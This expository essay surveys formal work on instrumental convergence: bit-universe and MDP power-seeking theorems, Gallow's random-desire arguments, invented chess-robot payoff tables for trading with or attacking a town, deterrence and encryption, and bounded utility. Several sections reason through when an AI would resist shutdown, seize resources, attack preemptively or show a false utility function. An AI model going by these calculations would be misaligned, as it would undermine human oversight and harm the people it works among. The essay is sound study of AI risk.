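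In the model, the agent is outside every region, so nobody can switch it off unless the modeller adds a special rule. It also has no use for extra computing power for planning, because it already finds the best strategy without any. The model therefore handles energy and matter much better than computing power, the first resource Omohundro's chess robot would seek. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggested letting the agent act more often once it has certain resources, but called such additions somewhat ad hoc.

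No real agent could compare every strategy. Even ten regions, with four actions in each and twenty steps, would allow 4²⁰⁰ sequences of actions, or about 10¹²⁰. "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" argues that a powerful system that roughly maximised utility would very likely strip the same regions as the model's ideal agent if it could work out how. The paper also says that the model can't show when a limited agent would start doing so. The model includes rivals only as parts of a region whose behaviour the agent can predict.

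According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, results that depend on such specific rules can give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of goals and situations. A commenter on the online explanation *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’* objected to calling the thesis proven, since a claim about real agents isn't a mathematical fact. The commenter expected the same pattern to appear in many other toy models, but wanted to know how sensitive the result was to changes in this one.

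Theorem 1 fails if the agent loses a small amount of utility for acting in a region, because the strategies that take resources no longer tie with those that don't. Theorem 2 is less sensitive to this change. If wood is worth 12 extra trophies, the robot will still cut it when doing so means giving up one.

### An agent that already has enough

Theorem 2 doesn't apply to an agent that can reach its best possible outcome with the resources it has. Suppose the workshop starts as 111 and the agent is indifferent to the village. It already has 3 points, the most it can get, so burning village bits gains it nothing. If the workshop starts as 110, every optimal strategy burns at least one village bit to complete it, but burning the other two gains the agent nothing.

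Even when the agent has no reason to burn the village, it also has no reason to spare it, and by Theorem 1 burning it is still one of the optimal strategies. If the agent with a complete workshop chose at random among the eight possible sets of village bits to burn, including the empty set, it would leave the village whole only one time in eight. Here any positive weight on the village's 1s, however small, would protect it, because sparing it would then be strictly better.

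The stripping in the Bit Universe therefore depends on there being 0s to fill elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assumed there are at least as many of them as the region has bits. An agent whose goal always leaves another 0 to fill will keep taking energy, while one with three bits to set will need at most three units. The theorems take the goal as given, so they can't show which kind of goal is more common.

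## For how many goals is seeking more resources the best choice?

Omohundro claimed that more resources would help with "almost any goal". Testing this claim means comparing how many goals favour acquiring resources with how many don't. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed what they described as the first formal theory for such comparisons. They counted the goals for which it is best to keep more outcomes within reach, which is similar to acquiring resources but not the same.

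### One room or three

The agents act in a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards. The world is in one of a finite number of states, and the agent's action determines either the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function, which assigns a number to each state, represents the agent's goal. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

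Suppose a robot at a junction can go left into a room, or right into a hall with three doors that each lead to a different room. Once it enters any of the four rooms, it stays there forever. The robot's only goal is to maximize its average reward over an endless future, so the reward it collects before it reaches a room makes no difference.

One way to represent ignorance of the robot's goal is to draw each room's reward independently from the same distribution, say between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. Each of the four rooms then has the same chance of being the best. Three are on the right, so going right is best three times in four. With 999 rooms on the right, it would be best 99.9 per cent of the time.

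Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as its ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, with later rewards counting for less. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in *s* now, because the agent can't change it. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and higher for an agent that cares more about the distant future. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

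For the robot, POWER at γ = 1 is the average reward of the best room it can still reach. In the left room, it can reach only one room, whose reward averages 1/2. In the hall, it can reach three, and the best of their rewards averages 3/4, so the robot has more power there by this measure.

### Swapping the rewards

The robot's odds of three in four depend on assuming independent draws from one distribution. Turner and colleagues replaced this assumption with a symmetry argument.

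A reward function that puts 10 in the left room and 3, 2 and 1 in the rooms on the right favours going left. Swapping the 10 with the 3 makes it favour going right. Every reward function that favours the left can be paired in this way with one that favours the right, and no two have the same partner, so at least as many rearrangements favour the right as the left. Of the 24 ways to assign these four rewards to the rooms, 6 favour the left and 18 favour the right.

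The general result applies when the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, with only the names of the states changed. Under some further conditions about which states the agent can reach by other routes, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the action with more options as favour the other. "Most" can therefore mean as little as half. The robot's majority is three to one because three rooms can each be swapped with the one on the left. Turner and colleagues left open whether more such swaps always strengthen the tendency.

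They applied a version of the result to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays in a "game over" state forever, like the robot's left room. A living player can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions on the game's states, even though most of these functions don't resemble the game's actual scoring. Similarly, if being switched off leaves an agent in one state forever, avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions.

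### More options without more resources

Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents that care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents, but their paper contains no theorem about resources. They also wrote that they did not yet formally understand when a power-seeking agent would disempower others.

The conjecture is plausible when resources add options without removing any. But acquiring a resource often rules out other outcomes. Turner and colleagues gave the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Their result suggests that, for most goals, it is best for the robot not to break the vase immediately, because it can't restore the vase later.

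A robot that melted down a museum's bronze statues would have more metal to work with, but could never again reach an outcome in which the statues survive. If it can still melt them next year, waiting lets it choose later between preserving the statues and using the metal. Keeping options open can therefore be a reason to delay acquiring resources.

The action that leads to more power isn't always the best one. In one example, the more powerful position gives access to three long-run outcomes, and the less powerful one to two of the same three. With uniform random rewards, the first has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3, but moving to the first is optimal only a third of the time. The rest of the time, the agent prefers one of the two shared outcomes, and going through the more powerful position would be a detour.

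An agent's power also depends on what it knows. It would be odd to say that everyone has the power to win the lottery, even though anyone could in principle choose the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where the right-hand path leads to three end states and the left-hand path to two. Two of the three on the right each require one particular action out of an astronomical number. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find them, so in practice it has more power on the left. For such agents, they propose a second measure of power, based on the best policy the agent knows instead of the best one that exists.

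### Desires drawn at random

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asked a similar question using ordinary decision theory. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires nobody has designed and, for the sake of argument, treated those desires as a random draw from all possible desires. He assumed that every outcome has the same expected utility before the draw, that Sia is equally likely to value an outcome above or below that level, and that how much she values one outcome is independent of how much she values another.

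Under these assumptions, when Sia makes a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them brings her more resources.

This is compatible with the robot's odds of three in four, because the robot chooses the door itself, knowing what it wants. If a machine in the hall instead chose one of the three doors at random, going right would be worth the average of three draws, which is better than a single draw only half the time. Gallow found the same effect in decisions with several stages, where Sia is biased towards acts that give her more choices later.

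Gallow also found that when Sia has three or more acts to choose from, she is more likely to pick one that leaves less to chance. An act with many possible results is worth their average to her, which is usually middling and so seldom the best on a long list, while an act with a certain result may be worth a great deal or very little. Gallow measured how little an act leaves to chance by taking the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible results. A certain result scores 1, a coin toss about 0.71 and four equally likely results 0.5.

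In his example with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. The bias is limited, because each of *n* acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, or 25 per cent when there are three. The bias may also work against some of Bostrom's instrumental goals, such as self-improvement, which may leave more to chance because Sia can't predict what she would choose after becoming more intelligent.

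Gallow found a third bias, towards the AI keeping its present desires, but none towards acquiring resources as such. He concluded that these biases at best weakly support the view that a superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe. In an online discussion of a draft, he said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision where they conflicted.

The example of the robot with 999 rooms on the right shows that a bias towards having more choices later can be very strong. It is harder to tell which real actions leave an agent with more choices. Taking control of a planet, for example, makes some futures possible and rules out others, including every future in which its inhabitants keep governing themselves.

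Gallow's assumption of independence is also doubtful, since agents with most recognisable goals value similar outcomes similarly. An agent that wants trophies, for example, doesn't care how they are arranged on the shelf. If the three rooms on the right were identical in every respect the robot cared about, they would count as one room, and its chance of going right would drop from three quarters to a half. Gallow responded to critics of his distribution by asking which one they would use instead.

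### When power can be ranked

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* drops the independence assumption. It assumes only that a random utility function favours no outcome in advance, that no range of utilities is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. It then compares positions by the set of lotteries available from each. A lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities.

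If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more lotteries. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose the position with the larger set, because it can do slightly better there whatever it wants.

Such an agent will also accept some risk to reach the more powerful position. Suppose its expected utility is 0.6 where it is and 0.9 in the more powerful position, and a failed attempt would leave it with 0. It will make the attempt if the chance of failure is below one third.

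Few real choices are this simple, since most actions open some possibilities and close others. The paper proves that no ranking of positions by power can both cover every case and predict what random agents will tend to choose. An example with four possible outcomes illustrates the proof. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get an equal chance of each of the other three. In a second position, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

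| What the agent wants | Expected utility if it rules one out | Expected utility if it makes one likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the position that lets it avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers the position that lets it aim for the one good outcome. Which position more agents would choose therefore depends on whether easily pleased agents are more common.

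The problem disappears if an agent can get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser could do better, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. The paper therefore argues that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI with a good chance of gaining such power than of one with many strong rivals, for which seeking power is usually risky and can rule out things it wants, such as a quiet life.

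The paper replies to those who see only a modest bias that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. That is a fair point about how much risk people should accept. But the 50 per cent figure would have to come from evidence about the AI, since the paper doesn't argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

### From a salary to a takeover

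*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* uses its author as an example. He hopes to receive a salary every month and would find many uses for more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Far fewer people would want to rule the world.

These cases illustrate the paper's distinction between finding power useful, seeking it, and seeking it on a catastrophic scale. The strongest claim, which the paper calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit," is that many agents will seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. An agent may find power useful but stop seeking it long before that point.

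The paper argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. An agent that avoids shutdown keeps its options open, but it might use them to help people or save whales. Resistance to shutdown matters most if the agent is already doing something terrible, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

Another objection concerns what counts as an option. The paper imagines giving an agent access to "Dreamland", a closed network of states that it can never leave, where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. Suppose the robot's left room becomes a Dreamland with 100 rooms, each containing a different number of sheep, while the right still has three. By the same count as before, going left is best for 100 out of every 103 random goals. If this count soundly predicts what an agent will do, designers can make an agent harmless by telling it about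 Dreamland.

A defender could reply that no sensible agent would care which number of sheep it was counting, so the 100 rooms should count as one. The paper accepts that this reply has force but argues that it abandons the counting method. Once some outcomes count as the same because agents are unlikely to tell them apart, the result depends on what agents are likely to want, which the method was supposed to avoid relying on.

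The reply doesn't help Dreamland as a safety measure either. An agent that regards all the rooms as equivalent has no more reason to enter Dreamland than to let itself be switched off. Dreamland undermines one argument for the danger but gives no reason to think the danger is small.

### Milk, oak trees and superconductors

Some goals give an agent no reason to acquire more resources. Gallow imagined that Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. She needs the milk and a way to carry it, but stopping to gather other resources or improve her technology would delay the delivery.

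An agent's goal may also rule out a particular means. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, gives the example of an agent that wants to make paperclips without using superconductors. Superconducting cables might be the best way to carry energy for almost every other goal, but this agent won't build them. Similarly, someone who treasures a particular oak tree won't cut it down for wood, however many other goals would favour doing so.

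The article also describes a more practical exception, an agent that has a limited task and loses utility for having a large effect on the world. Such an agent should take only the minimum it needs. Arbital considers these agents rare among possible designs, so engineers would have to build them deliberately, and a failed attempt would probably produce the more common kind that seeks more resources.

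Arbital gives a test for the common kind. An agent will use every joule it can get if, for each of its plans, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. A paperclip maximiser passes because it can always make another paperclip. An agent that wants a single button to stay pressed may also pass, because it could use another star's energy to make the button slightly safer. Sia passes only if she has some use for the energy that doesn't delay the milk.

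To show that seeking resources is the best choice for a goal, one must show that it helps more than the alternatives, not just that it helps. In Arbital's example, a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco is better than no ticket, but nobody should buy it if another seller charges $400. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues more generally that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote a goal. According to Arbital, "acquire resources" covers such a broad range of plans that the best way to make paperclips is unlikely to involve acquiring none.

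### Which goals should count?

Gallow proved that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each of them. Among all logically possible goals, then, infinitely many favour seeking more resources and infinitely many favour not seeking them, so "most goals" has no meaning until someone specifies how much weight each goal gets.

Turner and colleagues gave every rearrangement of a reward function equal weight, but acknowledged that people might be more likely to specify some than others. Arbital suggests counting short computer programs instead. It considers programs of 20 to 1,000 bits that could work as utility functions, and calls a strategy convergent if at least 90 per cent of them appear to favour it, a threshold it describes as arbitrary. Nobody has done this count. The number of possible programs doubles with each added bit, so before any filtering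 about half of them would be exactly 1,000 bits long, and the typical goal would be far more complicated than making paperclips.

Arbital makes a claim about the space of possible designs and says explicitly that it is not forecasting what any laboratory will build. A forecast needs the probability that designers and their training methods will produce each goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* illustrates this with its author's own values, which rate helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit one.

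Suppose the designers of the robot at the junction want it to go left and switch itself off, and training gives it that goal 90 per cent of the time. In the other 10 per cent of cases, it gets a random goal and goes right three times in four, so its overall chance of going right is 7.5 per cent. If training succeeds only half the time, the chance rises to 37.5 per cent. The theorem holds in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from how often training succeeds.

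When training goes wrong, though, an AI is more likely to end up with a goal that correlated with success during training than with a random one. In one experiment that the paper cites, an agent learned to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. It had come to value a resource for its own sake, which no one would have predicted from arguments about instrumental goals.

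The paper replies that this was a very simple system, and that more capable ones trained on a wide range of material are less likely to make such mistakes. It describes asking the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asking whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This is evidence that a model can recognise when the pursuit of a goal has gone too far, but a refusal in conversation is weaker evidence of what the model would do during a long task with real tools.

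Turner and colleagues agreed that designers usually try to specify good goals, so an arbitrary reward function is a poor guide to what they will choose. But they thought it might still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* reports a similar argument from the other side of the debate, that it is hard to identify useful goals for which power would not be valuable. For example, a company is more likely to build an expensive system to deliver milk to as many customers as possible every day than to fetch one quart, and the delivery system would have a use for more vans.

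## When does trade or restraint pay better than taking?

An AI system that runs deliveries and could use more vans can buy them, steal them or manage without. The acquisition drive would make the system want the vans, but it wouldn't determine which option the system chooses. That depends on how much each option would add to the system's expected utility, after subtracting what the system would give up.

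Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town owns a data centre that would let a chess robot win 100 more games. The robot can leave the town alone, which adds nothing. It can trade, by keeping the town's accounts in return for computing time. The computing time adds 60 wins and the bookkeeping takes effort worth 20, so the net gain is 40. Or it can attack and take the data centre. Preparing an attack means forfeiting 10 wins, and if the attack fails the town will switch the robot off, which loses it another 200 wins that it could otherwise expect. If *p* is the chance of success, attacking is worth:

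100p − 200(1 − p) − 10

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Attack | Trade | Leave alone | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −60 | 40 | 0 | Trade, leave alone, attack |
| 80% | 30 | 40 | 0 | Trade, attack, leave alone |
| 90% | 60 | 40 | 0 | Attack, trade, leave alone |
| 99% | 87 | 40 | 0 | Attack, trade, leave alone |

As the robot grows stronger, attacking goes from its worst option to its best, while its goal stays the same. Attacking becomes better than leaving the town alone at 70 per cent, and better than trade at about 83 per cent.

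### Less chance of winning, and less reason to try

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the drives are less threatening in an AI that might defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of doing so. Such an AI is less likely to win a conflict and has less reason to start one. If a robot has an 80 per cent chance of defeating a town but gains more from keeping the town's accounts, it won't attack, and the chance of the town's defeat is zero. An estimate based on the robot's ability alone would be 80 per cent.

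This reassurance depends on the robot having something to lose. Suppose its makers plan to scrap it next week, before the town would pay it, and it can expect only 10 more wins. An attack uses up those 10 wins but brings 100 if it succeeds, so the robot will attack if its chance of success is above 10 per cent. A robot with more to lose could still attack if it overestimated its chance of success, for example by believing it was 90 per cent when it was really 50.

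An agent that prefers a safe share to a gamble would want better odds than the minimum given in the table. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Salamon presented joint work with Shulman on giving AIs such preferences.

### Widgets and doohickeys

The robot would keep trading longer if trade were worth more to it. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, Hall used the economic law of comparative advantage to argue that AIs will always have something to gain from trading with people, however productive the AIs become.

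In Hall's example, a skilled worker can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while a neighbour, Joe, can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, the skilled worker makes 64 widgets and trades 12 of them for the 8 doohickeys Joe has made. The skilled worker ends up with 52 widgets and 8 doohickeys, which would have taken eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe gets 12 widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours.

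Joe is worse than the skilled worker at making both widgets and doohickeys, but he gives up only one widget to make a doohickey, while the skilled worker gives up two. Both gain if they trade at any rate between one and two widgets per doohickey.

But the gain can become very small. If a machine a thousand times as fast replaces the skilled worker, exchanging the same 12 widgets for Joe's 8 doohickeys saves the machine 1.8 seconds a day. If dealing with Joe takes two seconds of the machine's time, the machine will do better without him.

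A more serious problem is that the law compares trading with not trading and assumes that Joe keeps his workbench either way. Suppose the skilled worker is a program that could run a second copy of itself at Joe's bench. The copy would make 64 widgets a day there, while trading with Joe gains the program only 4. Unless seizing and running the bench uses up at least 60 widgets a day, the program does better by taking it. For the machine a thousand times as fast, the bench is worth 64,000 widgets a day and trade with Joe is still worth 4.

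If Joe owns the bench and can enforce his ownership, he can charge the original program up to 60 widgets a day in rent and stop working. If he rents the bench from a landlord, the program can easily outbid him, and he may lose his livelihood without anyone breaking the law. His income therefore depends on his property rights. The theory of comparative advantage assumes those rights, and having a comparative advantage does not protect them.

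Hall acknowledged that AIs might differ in ability much more than humans do, which could remove the evolutionary pressure towards returning favours. But he expected about a decade between the first truly general AIs and ones significantly more capable than people, with no single group in control. During such a period, many agents would be strong enough to make robbery risky.

### What a conqueror can't carry off

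Hall also argued that robbery captures little of what makes a society rich. He cited a 2006 World Bank survey that put wealth in high-income countries at about $439,000 per person. About $9,500 of this was natural resources, and about $76,000 was produced capital such as factories and roads. The remaining 80 per cent was intangible, mainly people's education and skills and the value of institutions such as the rule of law. A conqueror who drove everyone out would keep at most a fifth of the wealth.

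But the survey measured what these things are worth to people. A robot that can do its own engineering has little use for surgeons or lawyers, and may value a country mainly for its metal, land and sunlight. Hall's argument is strong for an AI that needs human workers to make its chips and run its power stations, but weakens as machines take over those jobs.

### Is cooperation useful for any goal?

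In 2008, Mark Waser used reasoning like Omohundro's to reach the opposite conclusion. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, he argued that cooperation, collaboration and trade are also instrumental goals that nearly any agent will adopt, so intelligent systems must become ethical. He called ethics "an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior", meaning that systems with different starting points tend to end up behaving ethically.

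*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) gives an example of how cooperation can benefit the one who cooperates. Four foragers search different areas, and by chance two get big hauls and two find nothing. One lucky forager shares her food with a hungry one, who survives. The other lucky forager keeps everything, and the second hungry one dies. When the luck later reverses, the survivor feeds the forager who helped her, and the one who didn't share starves. The forager who shared gave up little, because the last part of a big haul is worth little to someone who already has plenty.

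The example assumes that the foragers are about equally capable, so any of them may need help one day. A forager who knew she would never go hungry would not have this reason to share.

The history of life offers some support for Waser. *Creating a Cooperative Future* (Omohundro, 2009) describes it as a series of mergers in which cells joined to form bodies, and organisms joined to form hives and tribes. In a talk the year before, though, Omohundro pointed out that the members of each new group can still gain by cheating. Cells that reproduce more than is good for the body cause cancer, and bodies need complex mechanisms to suppress them. He also said that biologists looking for animals that return favours had found only two examples, vampire bats that share blood and ravens that share information about food.

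Benson-Tilsen and Soares accepted that agents will trade and cooperate, but only while they gain more that way than by force. They thought it reasonable to expect trade and cooperation from a machine that is not much more powerful than all of humanity. A machine with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage might be able to fill the land with robotic laboratories, to the detriment of the biosphere, and no one could stop it. It would build the laboratories if it gained far more from them than from trade and nothing in its goals counted against them.

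Waser's argument therefore makes trade a useful means alongside force. The chess robot, for example, trades when its chance of winning a fight is 80 per cent and attacks when the chance is 99 per cent.

### When taking isn't worth the effort

Tipler claims that resources are too abundant for machines to bother with humanity, which would give the robot a reason to leave the town alone. Suppose the robot has filled the asteroid belt with computers, so the town's data centre would add only 8 wins instead of 100. An attack still takes effort worth 10 wins, so it isn't worthwhile even if success is certain. Keeping the town's accounts isn't worthwhile either, so the robot ignores the town.

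Benson-Tilsen and Soares conceded that computers may be easier to cool in space and that solar panels may collect more sunlight in the asteroid belt. But they pointed out that a machine can use resources both in space and on Earth.

Abundance protects the town in this example because the robot has already won nearly all the games it can, so more computing power hardly helps. But a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible gets the same number from a tonne of Earth's iron however many tonnes it already has. The robot's new strength may also make attacking easier. If an attack can't fail and takes effort worth only 2 wins, taking the data centre brings a net gain of 6 wins.

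### Energy that only its owner can use

A weaker party can also protect itself by making its property useless to a thief. At the 2007 Summit, Omohundro proposed "energy encryption", in which the weaker system takes free energy, such as starlight, and scrambles it in a way only it can reverse. If a stronger system conquers it, the weaker system throws away the key. The stronger system therefore has a reason to trade instead.

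Hanson's robot in the maze, which ran on blank tape, suggests how an owner might make a resource useless to thieves. The owner of a blank tape could flip some of its bits according to a secret sequence, so that the tape looks random. Because flipping bits is reversible, the owner can restore the tape with almost no loss. To a thief without the sequence, the tape is as useless as a full one.

If such a store supplied 70 of the 100 wins that the chess robot could get from the town, destroying the key would leave only 30. After subtracting the effort of an attack, even a robot certain of victory would gain just 20 wins, so it would prefer the 40 it gets from trade.

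In his 2009 work, Omohundro connected the survival of weaker systems to a conjecture in computer science, P ≠ NP. It holds that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. He thought this difference appeared to let "some range of weaker entities" coexist with stronger ones, because a weak system can set problems that a strong one can't solve. For example, each bit added to a secret key doubles the number of keys a thief must try. If trying every key is the fastest method, ten more bits cancel out a thousandfold increase in the thief's computing power. Secure encryption needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, since a problem can be hard in its worst cases and still easy in most.

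Omohundro's proposal protects only resources that their owner can scramble. A conqueror can still use captured iron, burn a captured forest for fuel, and collect all the sunlight that later falls on a captured solar panel. A conqueror might also get the key that unscrambles stored energy by threatening something the owner values more than the energy.

### Threats, displays and wasted effort

People and machines can also deter thieves by threatening to retaliate, but Omohundro explained in a March 2008 talk that a thief might not believe the threat, because retaliating after the theft exposes the victim to more danger and may bring nothing back. The victim therefore has to commit to retaliating in advance, like an invading army that burns its own ships to show that it will not retreat.

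He suggested that an AI could commit itself by adding a reward for retaliation to its utility function and showing others its source code. But it would do even better to show a false utility function and hide the real one. Two AIs might therefore build a separate agent, both inspect its code, and then have it carry out their agreement.

Some animals can communicate honestly without such inspections. Omohundro described how a gazelle that sees a cheetah may leap four feet into the air instead of running. The leap wastes time and energy, so it is a believable sign that the gazelle is fit enough to escape. The cheetah chases a gazelle that runs instead, and both it and the leaping gazelle avoid a useless chase. Similarly, a town that can show an attack would fail may not have to fight.

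In a 2009 work, Omohundro considered conflict between machines that could redesign their own bodies. Each would make its structure so complicated that its rival had to waste resources sensing and modelling it. He called this "Mutually Assured Distraction" and argued that the waste on both sides would be an incentive for peace. If two machines start with 100 units of resources each and use half to confuse and watch each other, both are left with 50 and neither has gained an advantage.

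An incentive for peace may not be enough, because if one machine stopped first, the other could easily read its structure and attack. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* argues that even intelligent, rational agents may end up in conflicts that leave them all worse off, and that a conflict that is damaging by human standards may not be damaging to the AIs. The two machines might even make peace by dividing the nearest town between them, since the townspeople can't make either of them waste resources.

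### Offering an AI a better deal

Shulman suggested that people could reduce the risk from potentially dangerous AIs by committing to narrow the gap between what an AI gets from cooperation and what it would get from successful aggression. He also suggested building AIs whose demands for resources take little to satisfy. If the town raised the robot's net gain from trade to 70 wins, up from 40, the robot would attack only if its chance of success was above 93 per cent.

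Even this is not enough for a robot that is certain to win, because attacking is worth 90. To match that, the town would have to hand over the whole data centre and ask for no more work in return than an attack would take.

The robot also has to believe that the town will pay. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers AIs with unintended goals that dislike gambling with resources. It concludes that they would cooperate roughly when they think they are more likely to be paid if they cooperate than to succeed if they rebel. Doubt about payment matters to the chess robot too, although it doesn't mind gambling. If it expects the town to pay only half the time, keeping the accounts is worth 10 wins instead of 40, and it will attack if its chance of success is above 73 per cent.

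Property rights for AIs could therefore make people safer in some circumstances. If the law doesn't let the robot own anything or enforce a contract, it has only the town's promise of computing time. But a robot that can own things may use its earnings to become stronger, and a deal it accepted when its chance of winning was 50 per cent may no longer satisfy it once that chance rises to 90 per cent. If the townspeople foresee this, they may switch it off early, which gives the robot a reason to attack first.

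Omohundro expected AIs to want a kind of constitutional protection for personal property, because it would help them survive. This gives an AI a reason to support such rules while others are strong enough to rob it, but not if it becomes stronger than everyone else combined.

### An AI with a control problem of its own

Even an AI that would gain by taking everything may hold back from becoming strong enough to do it. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) presents an economic model that starts from a "jungle economy", in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker, fighting uses up no resources, and nobody can form a coalition. In this economy, an AI that is stronger than every human and always has a use for more resources ends up with all of them.

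A new AI would have no such strength, so Gans made it use resources to become stronger. Let f(s) be what a human of strength *s* owns, and c(y) the resources needed to reach strength *y*. The AI chooses the *y* that maximises what it has left:

∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

The integral is the total owned by people weaker than *y*. The AI gains by becoming stronger as long as the next person it could rob owns more than the extra strength uses up.

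Suppose people own 100 units, spread evenly, and the AI must use c(y) units to reach strength y. If c(y) is 100y², the AI stops at a strength of one half. It uses 25 units to become strong enough to take 50 from the weaker half of humanity, and it leaves the stronger half alone. If c(y) is only 40y², it takes everything. Real people would have more protection because they can defend one another.

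Gans then assumed that an AI can gain power only by switching on another AI that specialises in gaining power. The specialist would become stronger than the AI that switched it on, and would have a different goal. A paperclip maximiser would therefore face the same problem with the specialist as humans face with the paperclip maximiser. It would not switch the specialist on, because it would expect the specialist to take all its resources and leave it with no paperclips. It would still use AIs that specialise in research, because they have no power and it can withhold resources from them.

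The paperclip maximiser might try giving the specialist the goal of supplying it with resources. Gans argued that the specialist could never be certain it had finished, so it would avoid switching itself off and keep gathering power, using resources that the paperclip maximiser wanted for paperclips.

He concluded that an AI of this kind could get resources only through voluntary trade, and so could not make humans worse off. That conclusion is too strong, because voluntary trade can harm people who aren't part of it. For example, Joe loses his workbench if a program offers his landlord a higher rent.

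The result also depends on how likely the specialist is to be loyal. Suppose the paperclip maximiser can make 100 paperclips alone, 600 with a loyal specialist and none with a disloyal one. It will switch the specialist on if the chance of loyalty is above one in six.

Gans acknowledged that his argument fails if an AI can make itself more powerful without creating a separate agent and while keeping its original goal. He left open whether this is possible and recommended that researchers focus on finding out. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to take great care to preserve their utility functions. If they succeed, they will not risk creating a successor that works against their goals.

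In Gans's model, an AI that is stronger than everyone will still leave people some resources if it reaches a point where more would add nothing to its utility. This reason for restraint is separate from the one involving successors.

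## Does a goal that can be fully met end the wish for more?

More resources can stop being useful to an agent only if its goal can be fully met. A designer might therefore hope to make a machine safe by giving it a modest goal, such as making a million paperclips and then stopping. Whether this works depends on how the agent's utility changes as it gets closer to the goal, and on how sure it can be that it has met the goal.

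### Targets, ceilings and slow climbs

A target is a goal that the agent can fully meet. If the goal is to make a million paperclips, the agent's utility is at its maximum once it has made them, so making another adds nothing.

A utility function can instead have a ceiling that the agent approaches but never reaches, as with the chess robot's 1,000 wins. Utility can also keep rising without a ceiling but more and more slowly, as when each doubling of resources adds about the same amount of utility.

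The table compares three invented agents that hold R units of resources. Costs are in the agent's own utility.

| Utility function | Units wanted at a cost of 0.01 each | Units wanted at a cost of 0.0001 each | Units wanted at no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: R/10 up to 10 units, then 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ceiling: R/(1+R) | 9 | 99 | No limit |
| Slow climb: ln(1+R) | 99 | 9,999 | No limit |

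Bounded utility therefore doesn't guarantee satiety, the state in which an agent has no use for more. With 99 units, the agent with the ceiling has 99 per cent of its maximum utility. Its goal is satiable, because a limited amount of resources satisfies it almost fully. But a maximiser will still take the hundredth unit if it doesn't have to give up anything in return.

An agent with bounded utility may also need vast resources to get near its maximum. If its utility is R/(K+R), where R is the amount of resources it has, it needs K units to reach half the maximum and 99 times K to reach 99 per cent. If K is all the matter in a planet, the agent still gains utility from acquiring a hundred planets.

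### One more check

When resources are free, only the agent with the target stops, and only if it knows that it has reached the target. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, the AI might still give some probability to having hallucinated the work or misremembered it. Bostrom wrote that it would "quite possibly always assign a higher expected utility to continued action" than to halting, in a passage quoted in the online post *Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals*.

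*Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists this under "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure at people's expense. Another example on the list is a machine that uses up everything to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an agent that wants ten paperclips could do much the same.

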